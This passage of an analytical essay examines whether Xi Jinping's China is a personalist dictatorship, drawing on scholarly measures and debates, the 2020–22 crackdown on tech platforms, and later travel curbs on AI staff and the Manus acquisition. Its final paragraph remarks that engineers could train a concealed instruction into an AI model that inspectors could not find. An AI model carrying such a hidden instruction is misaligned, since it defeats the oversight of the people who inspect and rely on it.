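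The procedure for electing party leaders still looked regular. Asia Society's *Raising the Curtain on China's 20th Party Congress* describes a small, secretive preparatory committee that manages the choice of delegates and draws up the list of candidates for the Central Committee and the bodies above it. Someone who controls this stage can therefore change the whole leadership without changing the election procedure.

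### What Xi can do when colleagues disagree

Li points out that the general secretary has no veto and no casting vote, so Xi would lose a vote if four of the seven Standing Committee members opposed a plan he favours. But he decides when the committee meets and what it discusses, so he can postpone the item until an opponent changes his mind. He can also develop the plan in a commission that he chairs.

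His four opponents cannot call a meeting themselves and would find it hard to agree on a position in advance. The 2016 norms forbid members to form small circles within the Party. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) says that leaders who meet outside a formal, recorded session arouse suspicions of factionalism.

Hu had most of these procedural tools too, but Xi's status as the core makes opposing him riskier. The four have promised to safeguard his position, and the discipline commission must treat defending it as the highest principle. If they keep resisting, investigators can present a disagreement over policy as disloyalty. The threat is credible, since Kou counts eleven holders of the rank of "Party and state leader" who fell between 1992 and 2024, eight of them since 2012.

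So Xi probably seldom needs to overrule a majority of the Standing Committee, because colleagues who expect trouble for opposing him will not vote against him. This is an inference from the rules, as no published record shows the committee voting him down or Xi ignoring a vote he had lost.

### Xi over the Party, or the Party over the state

On one reading of this decade, Xi made himself supreme over the Party. Kou calls the result strongman rule and thinks Xi's personality was pivotal. On another reading, the Party took back power it had delegated to the state since the 1980s, and Xi acted on its behalf.

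Good evidence supports the second reading. The 2017 congress also wrote into the Party constitution that the Party leads everything, and the 2018 amendment put the Party's leadership into Article 1 of the state constitution, which had mentioned the Party only in its preamble. The Party groups inside the cabinet, the legislature and the highest court must report to the Politburo and its Standing Committee every year. In *Reshaping the State*, Tsai (2026) writes that Xi works through a stronger bureaucracy, whereas Mao attacked the bureaucracy through mass movements. Tsai leaves open whether this will preserve the Party's rule or only strengthen a personal dictatorship.

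Kou distinguishes the office of the top leader from Xi as an individual, which is a useful way to test the two readings. A successor can inherit the powers of the office but not Xi's personal authority.

| Change | Whom the text strengthens | Would a successor inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions that can instruct ministries, 2018 | The Party over the state | Yes |
| Core title, 2016 | Xi by name | Only if the Party granted it again |
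| Xi Jinping Thought in the Party constitution, 2017 | Xi by name | No |
| "The Party leads everything", 2017 | The Party over the state | Yes |
| Annual reports by Politburo members, 2017 | The general secretary | Probably |
| End of the presidential term limit, 2018 | Any president | Yes |
| Party leadership in Article 1, 2018 | The Party over the state | Yes |
| Power to direct the commissions, 2020 | The general secretary | Yes |
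| Two Establishments, 2021 | Xi by name | No |
| Investigators' duty to defend the core, 2021 | Xi by name | Not without new wording |

The texts support both the institutional and the personal reading. The Party gained power over ministries, courts and the legislature, and would keep it under another leader. Within the Party, Xi gained power at the expense of his colleagues. The Hoover Institution's *The 19th Party Congress* had already described the 2017 congress as leaving the Party in charge of China and Xi in charge of the Party.

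The idea that Xi is merely the Party's instrument is harder to defend. The Party attached the most important new duties of loyalty to Xi's name rather than to his office, and it dropped the only written term limit that applied to him. A party that wanted a strong but replaceable leader would have done neither. The Central Committee can still elect someone else every five years, but its members would have to do so while under orders to defend Xi, and from a list of candidates drawn up under his leadership.

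## Whether scholars regard Xi's China as a personalist dictatorship

Few scholars dispute that Xi Jinping dominates the Party far more than Hu Jintao did. They disagree about whether this makes China a personalist dictatorship, partly because they define the term differently. Liu (2021), in *Pronoun Usage as a Measure of Power Personalization*, describes two rival definitions. Under the first, a regime is personalist when no institution can check the leader, so a regime with a strong ruling party can hardly qualify. The second comes from the political scientist Dan Slater, who looks at what a leader does to his colleagues and separates who makes decisions from who carries them out. Under Slater's definition, a leader can take personal control of a strong party without weakening it.

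The question is also difficult because outsiders have limited evidence. They can see whom the Party promotes and imprisons, but not what happens when Xi's colleagues disagree with him.

### How the personalism index works

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz set out to record how dictators make decisions in practice, because many existing datasets covered only the formal rules. Their index uses eight yes-or-no questions about each dictator in each year from 1946 to 2010. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda sort the questions into two sets of four, one about the party and public office and one about the armed forces.

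The simplest score would be the number of yes answers, but this would treat every question as equally informative. The index instead uses an item response model, the kind that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from test answers. Each leader has an unknown level of personalism in a given year, θ, and his chance of a yes on a given question is:

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the level of personalism at which a yes and a no are equally likely, and a is how sharply the question separates leaders above that level from those below it. With invented values of a = 2 and b = 1, a leader with θ = 0 has a 12 per cent chance of a yes, and a leader with θ = 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The model estimates a and b for every question from the whole dataset and estimates each leader's θ from the answers about him. This θ is reported on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions with higher values of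 a carry more weight, so two leaders with five yes answers each can get different scores.

Some scholars classify whole regimes instead of scoring leaders year by year. In 1999 Barbara Geddes sorted dictatorships into military, single-party and personalist types, and later added monarchies. Each regime keeps one label for as long as it lasts. The Party has ruled continuously since 1949, so Mao's China and Hu's China share a label. Milan Svolik, a political scientist who studies power-sharing in dictatorships, objected that fixed labels make it hard to say when a single-party regime has become personalist. Yearly scores avoid this problem, but they have no natural threshold for personalist dictatorship, so scholars have to choose one.

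The original data end in 2010, two years before Xi took over, so they cannot show whether his rule is personalist. CNAS (2021), a Washington research centre, reports that personalist regimes rose from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010, the last year of the data on regime types. The scores that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use end in the same year. To place Xi on the index, scholars have to answer its questions themselves.

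### Xi against the eight questions

| Does the leader... | Xi | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| make access to office depend on personal loyalty? | Probably yes | Promotions documented, reasons for them disputed |
| found a new party after taking power? | No | Documented |
| control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Yes, at least since 2022 | Results documented, Xi's role inferred |
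| use that committee as a rubber stamp, or do without one? | Unknown | Cannot be observed |
| personally control the security apparatus? | Probably yes | Formal command documented, obedience in a crisis cannot be observed |
| promote loyal officers or force out officers from other groups? | Yes | Promotions and dismissals documented, motives inferred |
| create a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself? | No known case | Nothing in the public record |
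| imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Probably yes | Imprisonment documented, fairness disputed |

Loyalty is hard to code, even though it looks like the easiest question. Kou points to Cai Qi, who had ties to Xi from earlier in his career. Cai received six appointments between November 2013 and October 2017 and reached the Politburo without having been even an alternate member of the Central Committee. But Gueorguiev warns that officials have to profess loyalty to the leader whether or not they feel it, which makes real followers hard to identify. Of the 18 Politburo members outside the Standing Committee after the 2017 congress, Kou links 12 to Xi and Gueorguiev links nine.

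In 2018, Gueorguiev thought the Standing Committee looked roughly balanced between factions. The 2022 congress ended that balance, making it clearer who controls the committee. Its members owe their jobs to Xi, but they might still argue with him in private, so the committee may not simply approve whatever he decides.

The military questions mostly count towards personalism. Since January 2018 the People's Armed Police, a force of more than 600,000, has answered only to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs; before that, the cabinet shared control. Wen writes in *The Personalist Republic of China* that soldiers now pledge allegiance to the chairman personally, but that their heartfelt loyalty is far from guaranteed. Xi also brought down Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, two former vice-chairmen of the commission whom Jiang had promoted. Guo received a life sentence. He may have been guilty,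 but because the Party controls the courts, a researcher coding the case would have good reason to doubt that his trial was fair.

On this evidence, the answer for Xi is yes on five questions (only probably on three of them), no on two, and open on one. Turning these answers into a score requires the model's estimates of a and b. The two noes are also weaker evidence about Xi than they would be about most dictators, because he inherited a party with tens of millions of members and has little reason to found another.

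Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, two of the index's creators, applied it to Xi in 2018 with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, an American intelligence official, in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*. They judged that he had "not yet crossed the threshold" but was moving closer. Loyalty to him decided who got high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the top Party body and the security forces. But he had no force of his own like Vladimir Putin's National Guard, and his officials had risen through a party that still valued competence.

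That verdict came before the 2022 congress. By 2025, Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, an article based on interviews with the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen and a colleague, listed China among the countries that had become personalist dictatorships. One of its reasons, that Xi has made himself president, Party leader and head of the military, is weak because Jiang and Hu held all three posts too. Knutsen's picture of dictators who settle policy with "their wives, their cousins, or their three buddies" also fits Xi badly, since he issues many written regulations and works through large commissions.

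Liu's own method uses public speeches, so it does not require knowledge of closed meetings. She counted pronouns in major scheduled speeches by the leaders of China, Singapore and Taiwan; the Chinese speeches run to 2016. Her theory is that a constrained leader says "I" more often, to claim credit and limit blame, while an unconstrained one says "we" because he presumes to speak for everyone. The ratio of "I" to "we" was higher where leaders faced more constraints, and it fell before other measures showed those constraints weakening. The ratio could give early warning of personal rule, but it measures how constrained a leader feels, not whether his colleagues could stop him.

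### Shirk and Fewsmith on the rules before Xi

Shirk holds that China has returned to personalistic rule. Her best evidence is that Xi promoted no successor in 2017, breaking with the practice of voluntary retirement that Jiang and Hu had followed. Jiang, she writes, was the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being overthrown. Shirk suggests that authoritarian regimes may move back and forth between personal and collective rule, whereas many people had expected China to keep becoming more bound by law.

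Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, agrees that Xi's rule is highly personal but denies that institutions ever bound Xi's predecessors. His standard is demanding: elite politics is institutionalised only if widely accepted rules, which are hard to change, decide how leaders are chosen. China has no outside body to enforce such rules, so leaders push them aside when they become inconvenient, which he calls "false institutionalization".

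According to Fewsmith, other powerful people restrained the leaders before Xi. As premier in the 1980s, Zhao Ziyang ran economic policy but could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, because Deng had to share power with Chen Yun, a more conservative veteran. Hu Yaobang could not control the Propaganda Department even though he was general secretary. Jiang had little control over the army until Deng purged Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, the brothers who dominated it.

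Even Hu's orderly rise in 2002 depended on Deng's choice of him years earlier. In 1997 Qiao Shi, whom Jiang was pushing into retirement, told senior Party members that Deng had chosen Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved the choice. This made it very hard for Jiang to install his own aide, Zeng Qinghong. Jiang then surrounded Hu with allies of his own. The Standing Committee grew from seven to nine members and took in two of Jiang's protégés, the Party secretaries of Shanghai and Beijing. Xinhua announced their move to the central leadership only on 22 October, shortly before the congress. Jiang also stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission and promoted Xu and Guo to vice-chairmen. Hu never managed to put his own followers in those two posts during his ten years as general secretary.

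Fewsmith is more convincing about Hu, because the influence of Jiang's allies is enough to explain Hu's weakness without reference to the rules. But Fewsmith probably goes too far if he means that norms never mattered. As he acknowledges, congresses have met every five years since 1977, even when the leaders were badly divided, and the elite generally accepted the retirement rules. Deng's choice of Hu also survived Deng's death in 1997, partly because the Standing Committee had endorsed it. Jiang's rivals could hold him to that formal decision, which was a modest constraint on him.

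### A strongman who works through the Party

Kou accepts that Xi is a strongman but also stresses the Party's growing power over the government and the state's growing control over society. He thinks the old system of equal votes and compromise lasted because neither Jiang nor Hu could promote enough followers to form a majority at the top. By 2012 both men's influence was fading, and a scandal that year had shaken the leadership. This gave Xi an unusual opportunity, and Kou thinks Xi's personality explains why he used it so fully. Kou concludes from Xi's use of the word "struggle" in public statements that Xi sees politics as conflict and believes he is destined to lead China's revival. This is the weakest part of the case, because "struggle" is standard Party vocabulary and the wording may be his speechwriters' rather than his own.

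In the concluding chapter of *Reshaping the State*, Tsai draws on 12 case studies to show how much Party machinery Xi has built or strengthened. The Organisation Department, which handles personnel, is expected to object when a superior proposes an unsuitable candidate, and Party secretaries answer for bad promotions. Governments at every level now have big data bureaus to collect information. "Smart city" systems, which use digital technology to run urban services, make residents' lives more convenient, but Tsai thinks their main purpose is to help carry out the centre's instructions and keep order.

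Unlike Mao, Xi relies on institutions to get his way. Tsai concludes that China's institutions for governing succession have weakened, while those for carrying out policy have grown stronger.

Much of the argument about whether Xi has strengthened or destroyed institutions arises because the word "institution" covers both rules that constrain a leader, such as mandatory retirement, and departments that enforce his orders. Xi has reason to weaken such rules and strengthen the departments. When Fewsmith says Chinese politics has not institutionalised, he means the rules for choosing and restraining leaders. Tsai mostly studies the departments, so the two accounts are compatible.

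### Whether Leninist parties tend towards one leader

A Leninist party requires its lower bodies to obey higher ones and allows no other organisation to compete with it for power. Fewsmith argues that such parties concentrate power at the top, and that norms of sharing power usually fail to prevent this.

He asks readers to imagine becoming general secretary and finding about 25 people around the table, some friendly and some less so. To get anything done, or even to survive, the new leader needs allies in the most important posts, including those that control personnel, propaganda, the police, state security, the flow of documents and the army. Each appointment of an ally makes the next one easier. The leader may still have to give important jobs to people he distrusts, because they are too powerful to exclude or because he needs a coalition. Such compromises can last for years, but they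 end when the people behind them retire, die or lose power.

The historian Joseph Torigian studies the power struggles after Stalin and Mao in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022). He argues that personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and control of soldiers and police mattered more than policy differences or votes in formal bodies. After Mao's death, Hua Guofeng led the Party, the army and the government, but he still lost to Deng, who had far more standing among the veterans. If Torigian is right, Xi's titles are weak evidence of how secure he is, and a unanimous vote may only confirm the result of a struggle that is already over.

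The research behind the Good Authority article, however, finds that a party resists personal control better when its leader rose through it, as Xi did, than when he founded it. The Soviet Union after Stalin is evidence that "always" is too strong, and so is Vietnam, which Science Norway names with Cuba as the closest thing today to a traditional communist dictatorship run by a group. China's record still fits the tendency toward personal rule fairly well. Of its leaders since 1949, Hu is the clearest case of one who held the top posts for a full decade without dominating his colleagues, and he had Jiang's appointees around him throughout.

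If Xi's personality was the main reason power became concentrated, his successor may well have to share it. But if the main reason was the Party's structure, the next general secretary will have the same reasons to concentrate power and much better tools for doing so.

### What earlier predictions got wrong

While Xi was heir apparent, Svolik wrote that he would be "expected to serve no more than two five-year terms". Svolik also expected him to answer to Party institutions that balanced two major coalitions as well as regional and organisational interests. Xi began a third term in 2022, and by then little remained of the coalitions.

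Other scholars shared Svolik's view. In 2003 Andrew Nathan had taken Hu's smooth succession as a sign that the Party was moving from factional struggle to settled rules. Alice Miller thought the leadership was increasingly inclined to consensus. Cheng Li thought competing coalitions had learned to compromise because their members had different skills.

Svolik's theory has held up better than his forecast. Under the theory, a dictator shares power only while his allies can credibly threaten to remove him. The forecast assumed that two coalitions would remain able to make that threat, but Xi purged or sidelined the leading figures of both. The theory implies that he would then stop sharing power.

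Those who stressed personal power made better predictions. The Lowy Institute's *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (2017) argued that each successful power grab would make insiders less willing to resist the next one, and found no sign that the trend was slowing. The Good Authority article predicted that China would become more personalised the longer Xi stayed. Even Gueorguiev, who was sceptical of claims that collective leadership was dead, wrote in 2018 that Xi could easily defend staying on as general secretary after 2022. The success of these predictions is good evidence that China was moving towards personal rule, but weaker evidence that nobody can restrain Xi, because a leader can stay in office for a third term and still lose arguments in the Politburo.

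### When "Xi or the Party" is a false choice

Gueorguiev, following Slater, argues that a leader's power and his party's strength need not come at each other's expense. Slater's example was Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister of Malaysia, who took control of a well-organised ruling party by filling posts with allies (packing), changing the rules of leadership contests (rigging) and creating new bodies to bypass existing ministries (circumventing). The party went on governing Malaysia while Mahathir made more of its decisions.

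Gueorguiev finds that Xi used the same methods in China with some care. Of the 12 top posts that Gueorguiev listed for Xi in 2018, seven had existed under earlier leaders and five were new. Xi had not taken over the discipline commission or the energy commission, which other leaders headed. He mostly created new bodies outside his colleagues' areas of responsibility, which no Party rule prohibited. A big data bureau set up in these years extends the Party's reach over the public, and also Xi's as long as he controls the Party, so in such cases it is a mistake to treat the two as alternatives.

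Whether Xi or the Party's institutions are in control matters when he and his senior colleagues want different things. Suppose he orders the bureaus to search the records of a Standing Committee member's family and three other members object. Whether the search goes ahead, and what happens to the three afterwards, would show who is in charge.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a documented case of the Politburo or its Standing Committee overruling Xi on something he cared about, with his opponents still in office a year later. There is a precedent under Jiang, whose colleagues blocked his plan for a national security committee in 1997. Kou's source for that episode is a 2013 report in the Hong Kong newspaper *Ta Kung Pao*, so a similar defeat for Xi might also take sixteen years to become public.

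The lack of any such case so far is weak evidence of personal rule. Outsiders would see no defeats if Xi's colleagues were too frightened to oppose him, or if he sounded people out beforehand and dropped the plans they disliked. Policy reversals are similarly ambiguous. China abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, only weeks after Xi had defended them at the Party congress. The public record is consistent with Xi changing his mind on his own or under pressure from colleagues.

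Outsiders can observe appointments more easily than disagreements among leaders. If several people with no ties to Xi joined the Politburo Standing Committee at the 2027 party congress, and one of them took charge of the army or of personnel, the case for calling China a personalist dictatorship would be much weaker. Another committee made up of Xi's associates would support that case, though outsiders would still not know whether those associates ever refuse him.

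## The crackdown on technology platforms, 2020 to 2022

Chinese internet companies grew for two decades under light supervision. Then, between November 2020 and July 2022, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, fined Alibaba, the country's biggest online retailer, removed the main ride-hailing app from the app stores and put most of the private tutoring industry out of business. Alibaba now makes some of China's leading AI models, so the campaign is good evidence of what the Party can force a private AI developer to do.

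It is less clear who gave the orders. Regulators published their decisions and the Politburo published summaries of its meetings, but most accounts of Xi Jinping's own instructions come from unnamed officials.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, also arranged loans. On 24 October 2020 he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality, because they lent only against collateral, and he compared the international banking rules to an old people's club. Ant was about to sell some $34 billion of shares, at a price that valued the company at more than $300 billion. On 2 November four financial agencies summoned Ma. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

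Jing Yang and Lingling Wei of the *Wall Street Journal*, citing Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, reported on 12 November that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale because the speech had angered him. In February 2021 Wei reported a second motive. Investigators had found that Ant's hidden investors included people linked to political families that might challenge Xi, among them a grandson of Jiang Zemin. No published document confirms either account. But the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai listing as recently as 21 October, and it is hard to believe that officials at that level would have made such an expensive reversal without an instruction from the top.

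Financial regulators had their own reasons to act against Ant, which kept only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged on its books, so banks carried nearly all the risk. In September the central bank had already published rules that would make groups like Ant hold capital as financial companies do. Draft rules of 2 November went further and would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, Xi decided when to act and how severely, but most of the substance came from the regulators.

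The action against Alibaba began more formally. On 11 December 2020 the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". Thirteen days later the market regulator began investigating Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its sites. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019. Rivals had complained about the practice for years, and in January 2020 the regulator had proposed changing the antitrust law to cover internet companies explicitly. Xi's documented role was as chair of the Politburo and of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which took up platform regulation in March 2021.

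Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months after the sale collapsed. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. Prosecutors never charged him with anything.

### Didi and the tutoring ban

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a data-security review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the regulator had suggested beforehand that Didi postpone the listing but had not forbidden it. Didi's managers seem to have treated the suggestion as optional.

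The best-sourced accounts of the Didi case describe the regulator's anger, and Xi's part in the case is unclear. On 6 July the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council published a document promising tighter supervision of overseas listings and data. They can hardly have written it in the six days since the listing, so the leadership was probably going to tighten supervision anyway. The regulator had also been gaining powers over data since the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and the legislature had passed a Data Security Law three weeks before Didi sold its shares.

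Xi's role is easiest to see in the ban on for-profit tutoring, because he spoke publicly about it. In March 2021 he called the disorder in the industry a stubborn disease, and in June he said that schools, rather than tutoring companies, should be responsible for teaching. The reform commission, which he chairs, approved the new policy on 21 May. The policy, published on 24 July, required companies that taught school subjects to children up to about 15 to register as non-profit organisations. It also barred them from raising money on the stock market and from teaching these subjects at weekends and in the holidays.

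For decades, education officials had wanted to reduce children's workload, and in 2018 they ran a campaign to inspect and license tutoring centres. They had not publicly proposed banning the industry from making a profit. In this case, the evidence suggests that Xi and his commission changed the policy's aim as well as its timing.

### Zhang's model of Chinese regulation

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *High Wire* (2024), explains why Chinese regulators left these companies alone for so long and then punished them so hard. She describes a pyramid with the top leadership at its peak, the agencies in the middle and the firms at the bottom. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

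1. The top leaders want growth and have little time for the details of regulation, so they leave these to the agencies. While the leaders are praising internet companies, an agency that punishes one risks taking the blame for any damage. The companies lobby to keep things that way, and problems build up.
2. A scandal or public anger catches the leaders' attention. They announce a change of direction, usually in general terms.
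3. Each agency now gains by acting fast and harshly, which demonstrates loyalty and wins it new powers. Firms seldom challenge the agencies in court, so little slows them down, and nobody adds up the combined effect.
4. The leaders learn of the damage late, often from falling markets or rising unemployment. They call for restraint, and the agencies become lenient again.

Alibaba's history fits this well. In January 2015, the market regulator at the time published a report accusing the company of tolerating the sale of fake goods. Alibaba complained publicly about the official responsible, and within days the regulator withdrew the report and said it had no legal force. In 2021, the regulator's successor agency imposed a record fine on Alibaba, and the company responded by thanking the agency.

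The summer of 2021 looks like the third step. Separate agencies acted against Didi, tutoring companies, food-delivery platforms and video games within about two months. On 28 July, four days after the tutoring policy came out, the securities regulator had to reassure international banks that the policy was not the start of a general attack on private companies. If one office had been planning the whole campaign, it would probably have prepared investors first.

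Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain the timing differently in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study. They think Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. In 2021 China's economy grew by 8.4 per cent and its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so the country looked strong enough to withstand a crackdown. A year later growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent, and ChatGPT had made Chinese AI look backward. The two explanations are compatible, since confidence among top leaders could set off the rush of agencies that Zhang describes.

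Neither distinguishes Xi's influence from that of his colleagues. Zhang's model requires a dominant central leadership, but a unanimous Politburo would produce much the same cycle as a single ruler. The model does suggest that even a very powerful leader has more control over starting a campaign than over how it unfolds, because the agencies respond to what they think he wants.

### The cost and the reversal

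Alibaba was worth about $850 billion in late October 2020 and less than $200 billion two years later. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which follows large Chinese technology companies listed in Hong Kong, lost about two-thirds of its value between February 2021 and mid-March 2022. The crackdown caused only part of these losses. Rising American interest rates, the United States' threat to expel Chinese companies from its exchanges, and China's zero-COVID policy also contributed.

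The damage to tutoring is easier to attribute. In January 2022, the founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said it had dismissed 60,000 people and lost 90 per cent of its market value. The industry had employed many young graduates, and Singer and Sheehan note that youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. They also report that foreign investment had turned negative by 2023, although the property crisis and tension with Washington also contributed a good deal to that.

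The retreat began on 16 March 2022, when Liu He, the vice-premier responsible for finance, chaired a meeting that promised to finish "rectifying" the platforms soon. The meeting also told agencies to be careful with policies that could hurt markets. The Hang Seng Tech Index rose 22 per cent that day. On 29 April the Politburo endorsed the change. Liu kept his post until he retired in March 2023, but no public evidence shows that he was resisting Xi. Xi chaired the Politburo both when it announced the campaign in 2020 and when it wound the campaign down.

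Regulators closed the open cases with fines:

- Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. In July the internet regulator fined it 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and fined two of its executives a million yuan each. New users could register again from January 2023.
- Ant paid 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) in July 2023. It has still not sold shares to the public.

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them that this was a good time for private companies to show their abilities. Ma sat in the front row but did not speak. Liang Wenfeng also attended. He had founded the AI company DeepSeek, which had surprised observers worldwide a few weeks earlier with a model close to the best American ones. His presence suggests that Xi wanted private companies back on his side because they could build competitive AI. The meeting also showed the entrepreneurs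 that such invitations depend on Xi's favour.

### State shares and travel limits at AI firms

The state kept some of the tools it had acquired during the crackdown, including the "special management share", a stake of about 1 per cent that carries unusual rights. In April 2021 an investor partly owned by the internet regulator's fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and now runs Doubao, a widely used chatbot. A similar investor took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. As far as is publicly known, the state still holds both stakes. They give officials a board seat from which to object to content or strategy, but the Alibaba subsidiary does not develop the company's AI models.

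Since 2025 officials have paid more attention to the people who build AI. In March 2025 Beijing advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Singer and Sheehan collected reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening investors before they could meet its managers and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone. These provincial officials were rushing to protect a company that the centre had just praised, as one would expect from Zhang's model.

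By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who needed approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which cited Bloomberg. The rule is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. It gives the authorities some leverage over executives who are allowed to travel, because their families may have to stay behind.

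The published law covers only part of this. In July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on leaving and entering China that took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

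The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out in *An In-Depth Reading of Order 841* that the regulation adds no general requirement to seek approval before travelling. If an engineer who has broken no rule still has to ask permission, that requirement must therefore come from another rule or an informal instruction. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian said in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how the government uses its wide powers.

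None of the published rules gives these powers to Xi by name. Ministries hold them under a State Council regulation, so a later leader would inherit them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that a second regulation, on investment abroad, took effect on 1 July 2026 and restricts sending technical staff to other countries. The State Council approved it on 17 April, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026).

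### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Ten days after that approval, the government used its strongest measure yet against an AI start-up, Manus. The company makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a remote computer, such as booking tickets or researching shares. Its founders are Chinese, but it had moved to Singapore. The American company Meta bought it on 29 December 2025 for $2 billion.

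In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

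On 27 April the planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told all parties to withdraw. Its office for the security review of foreign investment made the decision, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reported that the one-line notice gave no reasons and appeared weeks before an important summit. An office inside a ministry would probably not have taken that diplomatic risk without asking the top leadership. This is a guess based on the timing, and the public record does not show whether Xi himself decided.

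Meta complied, although it had owned Manus for four months. By June it had cut the company off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In the end, earlier investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) bought it back for $2 billion, according to a person close to Manus quoted in August in Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operation* (2026). Manus has been independent again since 1 September, with the founders in charge, as Caixin's *Manus Formally Resumes Independent Operation* (2026) reported.

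In mid-August the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China Reportedly Plans to Lift Travel Ban on Manus Founders*, again citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. The government has never publicly confirmed that the ban existed or that it has been lifted.

Beijing got Manus's American owners out without taking over the company. According to Bi (2026), in *Tencent Reportedly Leads Buyback of Manus*, the plan in July was for Tencent to become the largest of the buyers but remain a minority shareholder, and for Manus to stay in Singapore. Annual revenue had grown under Meta from about $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million, and one of the people Bi cites doubted that growth would continue at that pace without Meta. Beijing's order also could not erase whatever Meta's engineers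 had learned since December.

### What leverage over owners can achieve with AI

The authorities could reach Xiao and Ji because both men went to Beijing when summoned. A founder who has left with his family and has no business in China is much harder to threaten. This may be why the controls now start earlier, with staff who have not tried to sell anything. The controls could also backfire, since Bloomberg's September report, as InternetUA summarises it, suggests that ambitious specialists may leave China early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

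The campaign leaves little doubt that the centre can take a company away from an owner who stays. But most of its orders were prohibitions. Ant could not sell shares, Alibaba could not demand exclusivity, and tutoring companies could not make a profit. Officials can check from outside whether a company obeys such orders. An order to make a model reason better, or to make it loyal to one man, requires engineers who know how to do it and officials who can tell whether they have succeeded.

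In March 2022, the internet regulator tried to give companies technical directions through rules for the algorithms that choose what users see. The rules got platforms to let users switch recommendations off. They also required companies to spread "positive energy", but Singer and Sheehan judge that many such provisions were too vague to enforce. Before an engineer can test a recommendation system for positive energy, someone has to decide what to measure, and in practice the company's own staff would do much of the deciding.

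Inspectors with time and access can learn a good deal about a company. Seven agencies sent staff into Didi's offices in July 2021, and a year later the regulator announced that the company had illegally handled 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. Investigators can search and count stored records like these. But a large AI model keeps what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a database, so an inspector with full access to the computers could still miss an instruction that engineers had trained into it.

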